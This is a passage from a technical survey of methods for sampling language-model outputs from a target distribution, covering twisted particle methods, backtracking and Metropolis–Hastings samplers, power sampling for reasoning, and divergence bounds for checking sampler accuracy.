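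The lower bound is consistent with VGB's guarantee, which tolerates constant errors, because the two results concern different kinds of error. Bellman errors of ε at every step can compound, leaving an early twist wrong by a factor of (1 + ε)^T, and this happens in the lower bound's worst cases. VGB's assumption excludes those cases by requiring every twist to be within a constant factor of its true value. Conversely, a Bellman error of 1/T compounds to a factor of at most e, about 2.7, so any twist good enough for Zhu and Lu's particle bound also satisfies VGB's assumption. In that range, Zhu and Lu put VGB's running time at about LT³, with only logarithmic dependence on δ. Halving δ for greater precision therefore adds little to VGB's running time, whereas it doubles the number of particles the particle method needs.

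The Bellman error is too large for the particle bound to help in either failure example. It is up to 0.1 in the letters example and 0.86 in the late one. Token-by-token guidance can still get meaningfully close to the target when the Bellman error ε is above 1/(2T), although Zhu and Lu conclude from their bounds that it can't. Their bound of 2Tε is only an upper limit on the distance from the target, so a large bound doesn't show that the distance is large. For 100 letters, their threshold is 0.005, but the actual distance with an error of 0.1 is 0.19.

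Their assumptions also exclude the common case of hard rules. L has to be finite, so the twist can never be zero, but it is zero whenever a text breaks a hard rule.

### Which remedy repairs what

Particles do far better on the two examples than the general bound suggests. Suppose the sampler draws from the twist-induced proposal, resamples before each new token, and applies the real potential at the end. Each weight then depends only on the latest token, and one can calculate the resulting distribution directly.

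| Method | Letters: distance from target at 10,000 tokens | Late guidance: share of ones |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 0.98 | 50.0% |
| 10 particles | 0.19 | 71.2% |
| 100 particles | 0.02 | 72.9% |
| Target | 0 | 73.1% |

Resampling works here because each mistake shows up one token later, while the particles still differ in that token. Adding particles without resampling helps much less. For 10,000 letters, the forward KL from the target to the guided sampler is 11.3 nats, so importance sampling would need around 85,000 independent draws.

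Resampling fails when a mistake is detected too late. If a sampler resamples ten particles at every token and a mistake shows up in the score only 50 tokens later, all ten particles probably inherited it from a shared ancestor. Running the sampler again gives another result with the same bias, whereas VGB gets closer to the target the longer it runs.

When a left-to-right walk backtracks to fix an old mistake, it has to delete everything written since. Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026), in *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, avoid this by using models that fill in blanks in any order, so the walk can erase a token anywhere in the text. They prove that the number of steps still grows only with the square of the length, provided the twist is within a constant factor of the truth. VGB's weights can't simply be carried over to these models, because the walk would become exponentially slow.

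Neither particles nor backtracking can produce a text whose beginning has a learned twist of zero, because neither will continue from that beginning. Both also rely on the final potential, and a later section discusses its errors. In *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, Jeon and Tao (2026) extend backtracking to images and robot plans and identify another limit. Errors in the verifier only slow their sampler down, but the final distribution is wrong if the sampler can't exactly reverse the generator's steps. This problem doesn't arise in text, because deleting a token exactly undoes writing it.

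Searching harder for high scores can't replace any of these, even with an exact twist. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a task in which each text is 40 random bits. A text starting with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last 20 bits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. Every text starting with 1 earns about 0.000002. On average, texts starting with 1 earn twice as much as texts starting with 0, so beam search discards every text starting with 0, even if it keeps 500,000 texts at a time. Sampling from the target, with the reward as the potential, earns the full reward a third of the time.

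Better training can reduce the errors themselves, and the loss determines which errors shrink. Zhu and Lu point out that soft Q-learning directly reduces the Bellman error, the quantity in their particle bound. Regression on finished completions instead targets the exact twist, which is closer to what VGB needs. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when standard training methods can meet their assumptions, and how to divide computing power between training a better twist and running a longer walk.

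## Can a finished text be revised until it follows the target?

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts with a text, proposes a change to it, accepts or rejects the change by a rule based on the target, and repeats. The backtracking walk from the previous section is one example, but it spends much of its time on unfinished texts. Most of the methods below move from one finished text to another, so they can use the real potential at every step and need no twist function.

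### Cut, rewrite, accept or reject

The usual acceptance rule is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, named after two papers from 1953 and 1970. In its simplest form for language models, each step does the following:

1. Pick a position in the current text x at random.
2. Keep everything before it and let the base model write a new ending, which gives a text x′.
3. Move to x′ with probability min(1, R), and otherwise stay at x.

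The general formula for R is

R = σ(x′) q(x given x′) / (σ(x) q(x′ given x))

where q(x′ given x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Both target probabilities contain the same Z, so it cancels. The base model's probabilities cancel too, because x and x′ share a beginning and the base model is also what writes the new endings. If x has n tokens and x′ has n′, this leaves

R = φ(x′)/φ(x) × n/n′

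For the reward-tilted model, φ(x′)/φ(x) is exp((r(x′) − r(x))/β). The factor n/n′ corrects for the fact that the chance of cutting at a given position depends on the text's length. The chance is one in ten for a 10-token text and one in twenty for a 20-token text.

Suppose the toy model's texts have to end in B and the current text is AB. Half the time, the program cuts the text before the first token, and the base model then writes BB with probability 0.1. So from AB, the chain moves to BB in 5% of steps. By the same reasoning, from BB it moves to AB in 4% of steps. The two flows balance when AB has 44.4% of the probability and BB has 55.6%, which are the target probabilities.

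A chain that starts at AB is still there 52.9% of the time after 20 steps, and it needs about 50 steps to come within half a percentage point of the target. The number of steps needed to come within a chosen distance of the target is called the mixing time, and a chain with a long mixing time is said to mix slowly. Long texts slow mixing further because a late cut changes little, while an early cut discards everything after it and the replacement may well score lower. The steps also have to run one after another, whereas best-of-N can draw all its texts at once.

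### From single words to whole endings

Earlier text samplers made smaller changes. In 2018, Miao and colleagues edited sentences one word at a time. In 2022, COLD (Qin and colleagues) and MuCoLa (Kumar and colleagues) adapted methods from physics designed for continuous quantities. They represent the text as a list of vectors, nudge the vectors towards lower energy while adding some random noise, then turn them back into words. This requires gradients, so the program needs access to the model's internals and a scorer it can differentiate.

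Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the cut-and-rewrite proposal in *QUEST*, where they used it for machine translation. They generated 25,000 variants of one translation with each kind of proposal. Changing a single token almost always lowered the quality score, while rewriting the ending raised it about half the time.

QUEST's main experiments used a target proportional to exp(r/β) alone, without the base model, where r came from a neural network that estimates translation quality. The sampler ran for 128 steps with two 7-billion-parameter translation models, Tower and ALMA, between English and German or Russian. The evaluation used a different quality metric from the sampler's. QUEST gave a better combination of quality and diversity than ordinary sampling in six of eight settings. It did worse from German into English, where the test set included longer passages. Chains also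 got stuck on good translations, because the sampler then accepted only small changes. A run took about six hours for 2,000 source texts, compared with one hour for ordinary sampling.

### Reward models and best-of-N

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, applied the same proposal to the reward-tilted model and called the method QAlign. QAlign needs only new endings and reward scores, so in principle it works with a commercial model that hides its probabilities. They set β so that the chain accepted about half its proposals, which is convenient for sampling but means that the sampler's efficiency determined the target.

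QAlign takes a vote over all the texts the chain visited instead of returning the last one. For open-ended tasks, it picks the text that overlaps most with the others. The table gives percentage scores for Tülu3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, with 1,024 texts per question. The last row uses a version that its developers trained further with DPO.

| Method | Average | IFEval | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux |
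|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5 | 59.3 | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 |
| Equal vote | 62.3 | 72.6 | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 |
| Vote weighted by exp(r/β) | 59.2 | 49.5 | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 |
| QAlign | 67.1 | 75.4 | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| DPO model, equal vote | 65.6 | 76.2 | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 |

QAlign's 13.6-point lead over best-of-N overstates the benefit of the sampling, because an equal vote that ignores the reward model already gains 8.8 points. The fairest comparison is with the weighted vote, which is importance sampling for the same target. QAlign beats it by 7.9 points on average, but by only 3.3 without IFEval, which tests instruction following. The DPO model did slightly better than QAlign on three of the five tests.

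Best-of-N also got worse as it drew more texts. On GSM8K, with a reward model trained specifically for school mathematics and up to 4,096 solutions per problem, it was ahead of QAlign for a while, but then its error rate began to rise while QAlign's kept falling. Faria and Smith attribute this to QAlign's fixed target. As an earlier section showed, best-of-N instead resembles a tilted model whose β shrinks as N grows. By their formula, this β is about a third of the reward's standard deviation at N = 1,024 if rewards are roughly normally distributed. QAlign still depends on a good reward model. On GSM-Symbolic, where altered problems made the reward model less reliable, QAlign only matched the equal vote.

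### The power distribution

The same kind of chain can sample from the power distribution, which is p0(x) raised to a power α and renormalised. This distribution is the tilted model whose reward is the base model's log-probability, r(x) = log p0(x), with β = 1/(α − 1). With the usual choice of α = 4, β is one third, and a text half as likely as another under the base model becomes one sixteenth as likely.

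As the first section explained, this differs from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. The two can even disagree about which first token is more likely. Karan and Du give an example with three possible texts. Rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, it has p0(ab) = 0.44 and p0(ba) = p0(bb) = 0.28. With α = 2, the weights of the first token are:

| First token | Base model | Power distribution | Low temperature |
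|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.44 | 0.44² = 0.194 | 0.44² = 0.194 |
| b | 0.56 | 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 | (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314 |

The power distribution starts with *a* 55% of the time, while low-temperature sampling does so only 38% of the time. Low temperature favours *b* because *b* is the more likely token, even though both texts that start with *b* are less likely than *ab*. Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning, where a token can look promising but lead only to unlikely continuations.

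Their sampler writes new endings at low temperature instead of with the base model, because these endings are closer to the target. The base model's probabilities then no longer cancel, and the ratio becomes

R = p0(x′)^α / p0(x)^α × q(old ending) / q(new ending)

with the factor for the choice of position as before. In the example, a proposed move from ab to ba has R = 0.5, so the chain accepts it half the time. It always accepts the reverse move. This is how the rule corrects low temperature's preference for b.

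### Karan and Du's sampler

Karan and Du build the text in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a limit of 3,072, to avoid starting from a poor complete answer. After adding each block, the program takes ten Metropolis–Hastings steps. Each step picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites from there to the end of the current block. The temporary target for an unfinished text is the text's probability raised to the power α, which ignores how the text might continue. In the example above, the temporary target for the first token is identical to the low-temperature distribution, and only later steps can correct it.

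A test of the method in October 2025 used α = 4. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics, programming and science questions. GRPO was used to train the same model on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
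| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained over the base model on MATH500. Power sampling adds the other 5.8, but it generates many more tokens. The expected number is about (number of steps × length)/(4 × block size) times that of ordinary sampling. With 10 steps, a block size of 192 and answers of 679 tokens, the average on MATH500, the multiple is 10 × 679/(4 × 192) = 8.84.

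Karan and Du's largest lead over reinforcement learning arose partly because the training made the model worse at programming. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 21.3% on HumanEval before GRPO training and 13.4% after it. With power sampling instead, it scored 73.2%.

They also report that power sampling keeps the base model's diversity. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and about equal to the base model's at large k. This is surprising, since the power distribution with α = 4 is much narrower than the base model's distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) points out that sampling it faithfully should reduce the variety of answers. This diversity may therefore be partly due to ten steps per block being too few to reach the target.

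### When power sampling does not help

Zhang, Lu and colleagues repeated the method in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), using Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on MATH-500 and the much harder AIME competition. They kept α at 4, with 16 blocks of ten steps each, and gave every method up to 8,192 tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Power sampling | GRPO |
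|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

Their ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6, so the gain of 2.4 points on MATH-500 should be compared with Karan and Du's gain of 5.8 points over low-temperature sampling, not their gain of 25.2 over the base model. The gain is still smaller, and power sampling did not widen the range of problems the model could solve. In eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408. With the 8-billion-parameter model, power sampling scored below ordinary sampling and greedy decoding on both years of AIME.

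Power sampling also left more AIME answers unfinished. The share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The target may be part of the cause, because raising probabilities to the fourth power favours predictable text, and once a text has started to repeat itself, each further repetition is highly predictable.

Length has a similar effect in the other direction. Ten extra tokens, each with a probability of about 0.9, multiply a text's probability by about 0.35 under the base model, but by about 0.015 under a target that raises that probability to the fourth power. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* notes that the target therefore favours shorter answers. It also found that the benefit depends on the task. For one Qwen base model, a particle sampler raised MATH500 accuracy from 63.1% at low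 temperature to 70.6%, but on GPQA the two methods scored about the same. The paper's explanation is that sharpening helps only if the base model already tends towards correct answers.

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that sharpening can also make majority voting less accurate. Suppose a model can reach the right answer to one question through four texts with 15% probability each, and a wrong answer through one text with 40%. On a second question, one text with 55% probability is right and nine texts with 5% each are wrong. Sharpening with α = 2 lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 36% on the first question and raises it from 55% to 93% on the second. Average accuracy rises from 57.5% to 64.5%, but a majority vote over many samples, which got both questions right before sharpening, now gets only the second right.

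### Cutting where the model decides

Several papers in 2026 tried to make the chain mix faster. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, observe that a long answer contains only a few real decisions, such as whether to prove a theorem by induction or by contradiction. If the decision comes at token 10 of a 600-token answer, a random cut falls early enough to revisit it only once in 60 steps. Nearly all the other steps rewrite details of the same proof.

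Their sampler tends to cut the text where the entropy of the next-token distribution jumps, meaning that the model has suddenly become less sure what comes next. The probability of cutting at a position is proportional to the fourth power of the jump there. The acceptance ratio includes the probability of choosing that position in the new text divided by the probability of choosing it in the old text, which keeps the target unchanged. As a check, they rewrote answers to MATH500 problems from various positions, 16 times each. When the rewrites began at large jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% at small jumps.

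They also prove that in an idealised tree of answers, where all decisions are about equally good, the mixing time grows with the number of decisions. With random cuts, the mixing time is at least of the order of the text's length divided by the position of the first decision. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the new cuts raised accuracy from 73.1% to 79.0% on MATH500 and from 9.5% to 13.1% on AIME 2026. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the gains were under one percentage point on both benchmarks.

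An alternative, called best-of-N, is to use the same computation to generate separate answers and keep the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability. When Zhou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens, their sampler beat low-temperature best-of-N in five of six settings. But Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Talwar and colleagues that best-of-N achieves most of power sampling's gains.

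*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to save time as well. Its sampler skips any block in which entropy stays low throughout, which was 57% of blocks on HumanEval. Elsewhere, it cuts just before high-entropy tokens, writes five candidate endings at once and picks among them by weight. It ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original sampler on the same software, though the version that may revise the whole text was only 1.1 to 4.5 times as fast on MATH500. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the sampler only approximates the target, because it skips blocks and leaves out the correction for non-random cuts. Their headline accuracies are the best of four settings, and over eight repeated runs, only the improvement on MATH500 was statistically significant.

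### Parallel chains and prefetching

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, run several chains at once with different values of α. Chains with a low α explore freely, and chains with a high α concentrate on likely texts. From time to time, two neighbouring chains propose to swap texts. If their exponents are α₁ < α₂ and their texts x₁ and x₂, they swap with probability

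min(1, (p0(x₁)/p0(x₂))^(α₂ − α₁))

The swap always happens if the exploring chain's text is more likely than the other chain's. If it is half as likely and the exponents are 2 and 4, the swap happens a quarter of the time. Swaps take almost no time, because the program has already computed both probabilities.

While building this sampler, they found an error in the code behind Karan and Du's results. Once an answer had ended, no rewrite could extend past its current length, so the answer could get shorter but never longer. The acceptance rule should forbid moves that can't be reversed, but the code allowed them. In a two-token example, the faulty sampler's total variation distance from the target approaches 0.5 as it runs longer, while the corrected sampler's approaches zero. The published accuracies are valid measurements of the faulty sampler, but not of the power distribution.

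The next table shows accuracy with Qwen3-8B. The third and fourth rows are controls. In the third, the corrected sampler ran for as many tokens as the parallel chains used in total, and in the fourth, the same chains ran without swaps.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 83.9% | 55.8% | 72.7% |
| Original power sampling | 82.2% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
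| One chain, equal tokens | 85.6% | 59.1% | 75.3% |
| Separate chains | 86.0% | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Chains with swaps | 88.0% | 60.1% | 78.3% |

Swapping helped on every test, though on AIME the lead over separate chains was one problem out of 60. Running four chains used 3.7 times as much working memory as running one. *Power-SMC* (2026), which replaces the chain with particles, scored much lower on these AIME problems, at 65.0%. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, original power sampling scored below ordinary sampling on most tests, while the parallel chains never did.

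*PreSTO* (Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng, 2026) speeds up the original sampler without changing its output distribution. On a programming test with Qwen3.5-9B, the original sampler took 6.5 to 18.4 times as long as drawing one low-temperature answer, depending on the number of steps. It must accept or reject each proposal before it can start the next revision. PreSTO prepares for both outcomes. If the next cut comes no later than the current one, the next revision starts from the same beginning whether or not the current proposal is accepted, so the model can write the current and next endings at the same time. Between 67% and 95% of the decisions were at least 99% certain in advance, so the program can concentrate on the likely outcome. The median speed-up was 1.71 times for the original sampler and 1.91 times for the version with entropy-based cuts.

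Training can move all the extra computation out of the sampler. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model to imitate the power distribution, so that it can answer by ordinary sampling. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) connects the same target with reinforcement learning in which the model supplies its own reward. The connection follows from the identity in the section on reinforcement learning, with log p0(x) as the reward.

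### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

Power sampling became popular partly because of a dispute about reasoning models. Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning teaches a model little new and mainly makes it give answers it already considered likely more often. Base models tend to catch up with versions trained with reinforcement learning when both get many attempts. Karan and Du report that answers from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, cluster on MATH500 where the base model's average log-probability per token is highest, and that power sampling comes close to GRPO without any training.

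The narrow version of the claim is that training has roughly the same effect as raising the model's text probabilities to a power greater than one, which makes likely texts more likely and unlikely texts less likely. Power sampling tests this well because it uses no information about which answers are correct. In Karan and Du's experiment on MATH500, power sampling closed 61% of the gap between low-temperature sampling and GRPO. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it closed 18% of the gap between ordinary sampling and GRPO on MATH500 and gave no consistent gain on AIME.

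Zhang and colleagues also generated answers with Qwen3-4B-Base but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the way to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always does, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%. Keeping that opening but inserting the base model's most likely token at the disagreements gave 14.7%. Much of the gain therefore came from tokens that were not the base model's most likely ones.

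The trained model's AIME answers were also twice as long as the base model's, averaging 6,504 tokens against 3,248. A power distribution would normally make such long texts rarer, because it depends on a text's total probability. Karan and Du plotted the average probability per token, which can be high even for a long text.

These results are strong evidence against the narrow version on hard problems, though the sampler may partly explain them. With 16 blocks of 512 tokens and ten steps per block, a full-length run makes on average fewer than one cut in the first ten tokens, so it hardly ever resamples the beginning of an answer. Better samplers do help on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues' sampler roughly doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2026 compared with low temperature, from 6.4% to 13.1%. The parallel chains scored much higher, but they started from Qwen3-8B, which its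 developers had already trained to imitate larger reasoning models, so their scores can't show what a base model contains.

The broad version is only that training makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent, whatever rule selects them. It fits the replacement experiment better, since the base model wrote 96% of the tokens and could carry out a solution once something else had steered it. But a language model gives every text some probability, so no single answer could refute this version, and testing it requires a limit on the number of attempts. With 16 attempts per AIME problem, the base model solved 30%, the trained model 40%, and the mixture of the two 43%. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%, so training had also made some solutions harder to find.

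## How can one check that samples follow the target?

A high average reward shows that a sampler favours high-scoring texts, but not that it produces them in the target's proportions. In the tilted toy model, 66.4% of texts end in B, so the average reward is 0.664. A model that writes BB 66.4% of the time and AA otherwise has the same average reward but never writes AB, which makes up 29.5% of the target. An average reward higher than the target's is also evidence of a mismatch, as with a model that always writes BB.

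The KL divergence compares whole distributions, but each direction can miss errors that the other catches. As the first section showed, a model that always writes BB has a low reverse KL from the filtered toy model but an infinite forward KL. Conversely, a model that follows the filtered target half the time and writes AA the other half has an infinite reverse KL, because the target never produces AA. Its forward KL is only 0.69, because it covers both passing texts.

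### Both divergences depend on log Z

Let w(x) = p0(x)φ(x)/q(x), the importance weight. Substituting p0(x)φ(x)/Z for σ(x) in the two definitions gives

KL(q‖σ) = log Z − E_q[log w(x)]

KL(σ‖q) = E_σ[log w(x)] − log Z

The average log weight is therefore below log Z for texts from q and above it for texts from the target. For the shortcut that forbids A in second place, log Z is −1.71, and the average is −1.98 for texts from q and −1.41 for texts from the target. The differences from log Z are the reverse KL of 0.27 and the forward KL of 0.31.

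Some comparisons don't need Z. If two models have the same target, the difference between their reverse KLs is the difference between their average log weights. Loula and colleagues used this to compare samplers within a problem. Z also cancels from the sum of the forward and reverse KLs, which is 0.57 here. *An Easy to Interpret Diagnostic for Approximate Inference* (2021) builds a test on this sum. But estimating either one alone requires log Z, and the forward KL also requires texts from the target.

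### Bounding log Z from both sides

Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo each produce an estimate Ẑ that equals Z on average over runs. The average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs is a lower bound on log Z, by the same inequality that gives the variational bound in the section on reinforcement learning.

Zhao and colleagues obtain an upper bound by putting one exact sample from the target into the run:

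1. Assign the exact text to one of the N particles, which receives that text's next token at every step.
2. Extend the other N − 1 particles from the proposal as usual.
3. At each resampling, keep one copy of the exact text's beginning and fill the other places in proportion to the weights, which may copy it again.
4. Compute Ẑ from the weights as in an ordinary run.

The average of log Ẑ over such runs is at least log Z. This follows from treating all the random choices in a run as a single object. Ẑ/Z is the probability of those choices in a run with an exact text, divided by their probability in an ordinary run. The two equations above then apply to whole runs, with Ẑ in place of w(x). The average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs is below log Z by the reverse KL between the two kinds of run, and the average over runs with an exact text is above it by the forward KL. *Improving Mutual Information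 Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) derives such pairs of bounds in general form.

The table shows both bounds for the filtered toy model with the shortcut as the proposal. The true value is −1.71.

| Draws per run | Lower bound | Upper bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.98 | −1.41 | 0.57 |
| 2 | −1.89 | −1.54 | 0.35 |
| 10 | −1.75 | −1.68 | 0.08 |

The difference between the bounds also limits the sampler's error. A sampler returns one text from the run and discards everything else, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence. The forward and reverse KL between the returned text's distribution and the target therefore add up to no more than this difference. Their sum may be much smaller. With ten draws in the toy model, it is 0.014, while the limit is 0.08.

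### Where exact samples come from

Rejection sampling from the base model gives exact samples if the potential has a known maximum and the sampler accepts the base model's outputs often enough. Zhao and colleagues needed several hours to collect 2,000 exact samples of toxic stories, even with a model of 33 million parameters.

If the target is conditional on something one can simulate, one can get exact samples much faster. One draws a text from the base model and then draws the condition given that text. The text is then an exact sample from the target for that condition. In the toy model, one can sample two tokens and treat the second as the condition. When the second token is B, the first is A 44.4% of the time, which matches the target. Zhao and colleagues got their exact samples for infilling this way. The method yields only one exact sample per simulated condition, and the tester can't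 choose the condition. A sampler that does well on typical endings might therefore still do badly on an unusual one that a user supplies.

Zhao and colleagues treat exact samples as unavailable when the potential is a classifier's probability raised to the tenth power. This limit is practical, because such a potential still can't exceed 1, so rejection sampling can draw exact samples in principle. Kim and colleagues later applied rejection sampling to a target of this kind and accepted 0.06% of stories.

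### How close did each method come?

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues first tested the bounds on ten-token stories from TinyStories-33M that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Importance sampling from the base model generally found no such story. The lower bound stayed near −36 because they had added 10⁻¹⁶ to the potential to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The true value was probably around −12, since an exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Sequential Monte Carlo with learned twists brought the bounds together, and it needed far fewer particles with the twist-induced proposal than with the base model as the proposal.

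They then measured both divergences for six training methods on three tasks. In the first, TinyStories-33M generated 20-token toxic stories, with the classifier's probability as the potential. In the second, GPT-2 Medium generated ten tokens of a one-star review. The third was the infilling task described earlier, again with TinyStories-33M. Each cell shows reverse KL, then forward KL, in nats.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
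|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning twists | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

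The figures for twists are for single texts drawn from the twist-induced proposal, without particles or weights, so the full sampler would come closer to the target. Within each task, all methods' figures use the same estimate of log Z, so an error in it would shift all the reverse KLs by the same amount and all the forward KLs by the opposite amount, leaving the rankings unchanged.

On toxic stories, each method does well on the direction of KL it is trained to minimise. PPO has the lowest reverse KL, while contrastive learning and distributional policy gradient have lower forward KLs than PPO. The differences are at most a quarter of a nat. They are larger on infilling, where PPO has a lower reverse KL than contrastive twists but a forward KL 5.2 nats higher. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule of thumb, importance sampling would therefore need roughly 180 times as many draws if the proposal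 were PPO's model rather than the contrastive one.

Distributional policy gradient had a lower reverse KL than PPO on both reviews and infilling, although only PPO minimises reverse KL directly. The training objective therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself. PPO's results on reviews also varied widely between training runs. On infilling, distributional policy gradient could train on exact samples from the target, while PPO learned only from texts it generated itself.

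In a separate test on toxic stories, distributional policy gradient did better with exact training samples (1.51 / 1.50) than with the same number of weighted approximations (2.35 / 2.48). On reviews, contrastive learning gained nothing from exact samples. Zhao and colleagues recommend distributional policy gradient when exact samples are available and contrastive learning when they are not. Their evidence comes from small models and texts of at most 20 tokens.

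### Samplers that can estimate their own error

*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) modifies rejection sampling so that it needs no upper bound on the weights. The method draws a text x from a proposal q and accepts it with probability min(1, w(x)/M), for any threshold M. The accepted texts follow a distribution proportional to the smaller of p0(x)φ(x) and M q(x). Because this formula is explicit, one can estimate the acceptance rate, the total variation distance from the target and the forward KL for any M from a single batch of draws from q.

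They also prove an upper bound on the total variation distance: the target's total probability for texts with weights above M. In the toy model with the shortcut as proposal, AB has a weight of 0.1 and BB a weight of 0.5. With M = 0.4, the sampler accepts a quarter of the ABs and every BB, so it produces them equally often. Its distance from the target is 0.056, but the bound is 0.556, the target's probability of BB. The direct estimate can therefore be much more informative than the bound.

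One experiment used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on biographies. The target required all biographies to be about scientists and half to be about women. Only 1.8% of the base model's biographies were about scientists, and 7.5% were about women. The proposal was a model that Khalifa and colleagues had trained towards this target.

| Sampler | Scientists | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal alone | 69.0% | 27.3% |
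| Accepting 1 draw in 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| Accepting 1 draw in 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% |

When one in ten samples was accepted, both requirements appeared nearly satisfied, but the total variation distance from the target was still 0.27. The percentages of samples that meet each requirement don't show whether the biographies of scientists appear in the right proportions in other respects.

Markov chain Monte Carlo offers no comparable estimate. The probability that a chain ends on a given text is a sum over all the paths that lead there, which is infeasible to compute. Convergence theorems guarantee that the chain eventually reaches the target, but they usually don't give the number of steps needed.

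*Uniform Race* (Shin, Jun and Pang, 2026) removes the need to choose M. Its sampler draws N texts, divides each weight by a separate random number between 0 and 1, and returns the text with the highest result. If the largest value of σ(x)/q(x) is C, the total variation distance is at most (1 − 1/C)^N. In the toy model with ten draws from the shortcut, this bound is 0.012, while choosing in proportion to the weights gives an error of 0.059. With a real language model, C is usually unknown, so the bound can seldom be calculated.

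### What fails without an exact sample

Suppose a toy model has almost collapsed and writes BB 99.99% of the time and AB otherwise. A hundred draws will probably all be BB. Every weight is then 0.1, so the effective sample size is at its maximum, the estimate of Z is 0.10 instead of 0.18, and the estimate of the forward KL is zero instead of 3.4 nats.

The problem is visible in exact samples, because 44% of them are AB, each with a weight of 800. With 100 draws per run, the lower bound is about −2.3 and the upper bound is about −0.3. If the model's own output replaced the exact sample, the "upper bound" would usually be −2.3, below the true value of −1.71.

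The same weakness affects estimates made during training. Korbak tracked the forward KL and total variation distance with a moving average of Z, computed from the proposal's samples. The average improves as the proposal approaches the target, but it is imprecise when the proposal is poor. Eikema and colleagues' estimates have this weakness too, even with a million draws.

| Check | Without an exact sample |
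|---|---|
| Lower bound on log Z | Still valid |
| Upper bound on log Z | Fails, except that Z can't exceed the highest potential |
| Reverse KL | Can rank methods with the same target, but its size is unknown |
| Forward KL | Any estimate may miss texts that the sampler hardly ever produces |
| Effective sample size | Can reveal failure but can't rule it out |

A few exact samples may not be enough either. For each point in their comparison of particle numbers, Zhao and colleagues averaged 20 runs, each using a randomly chosen exact sample. A kind of text that makes up 1% of the target would be missing from all 20 samples 82% of the time.

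### Checks on larger models

Researchers working with larger models mostly use partial checks. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), which covers image and language models, compares generated samples with reference samples weighted to represent the tilted target. It cautions that matching the average reward does not show that the distributions match, and that even matching the full reward distribution does not show that the outputs match in other respects. The comparison works best when the tilt is mild, because a stronger tilt reduces the effective sample size. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the effective sample size is about 37% of the reference samples when the potential is exp(r), as in that paper, but only 1.8% when it is exp(2r).

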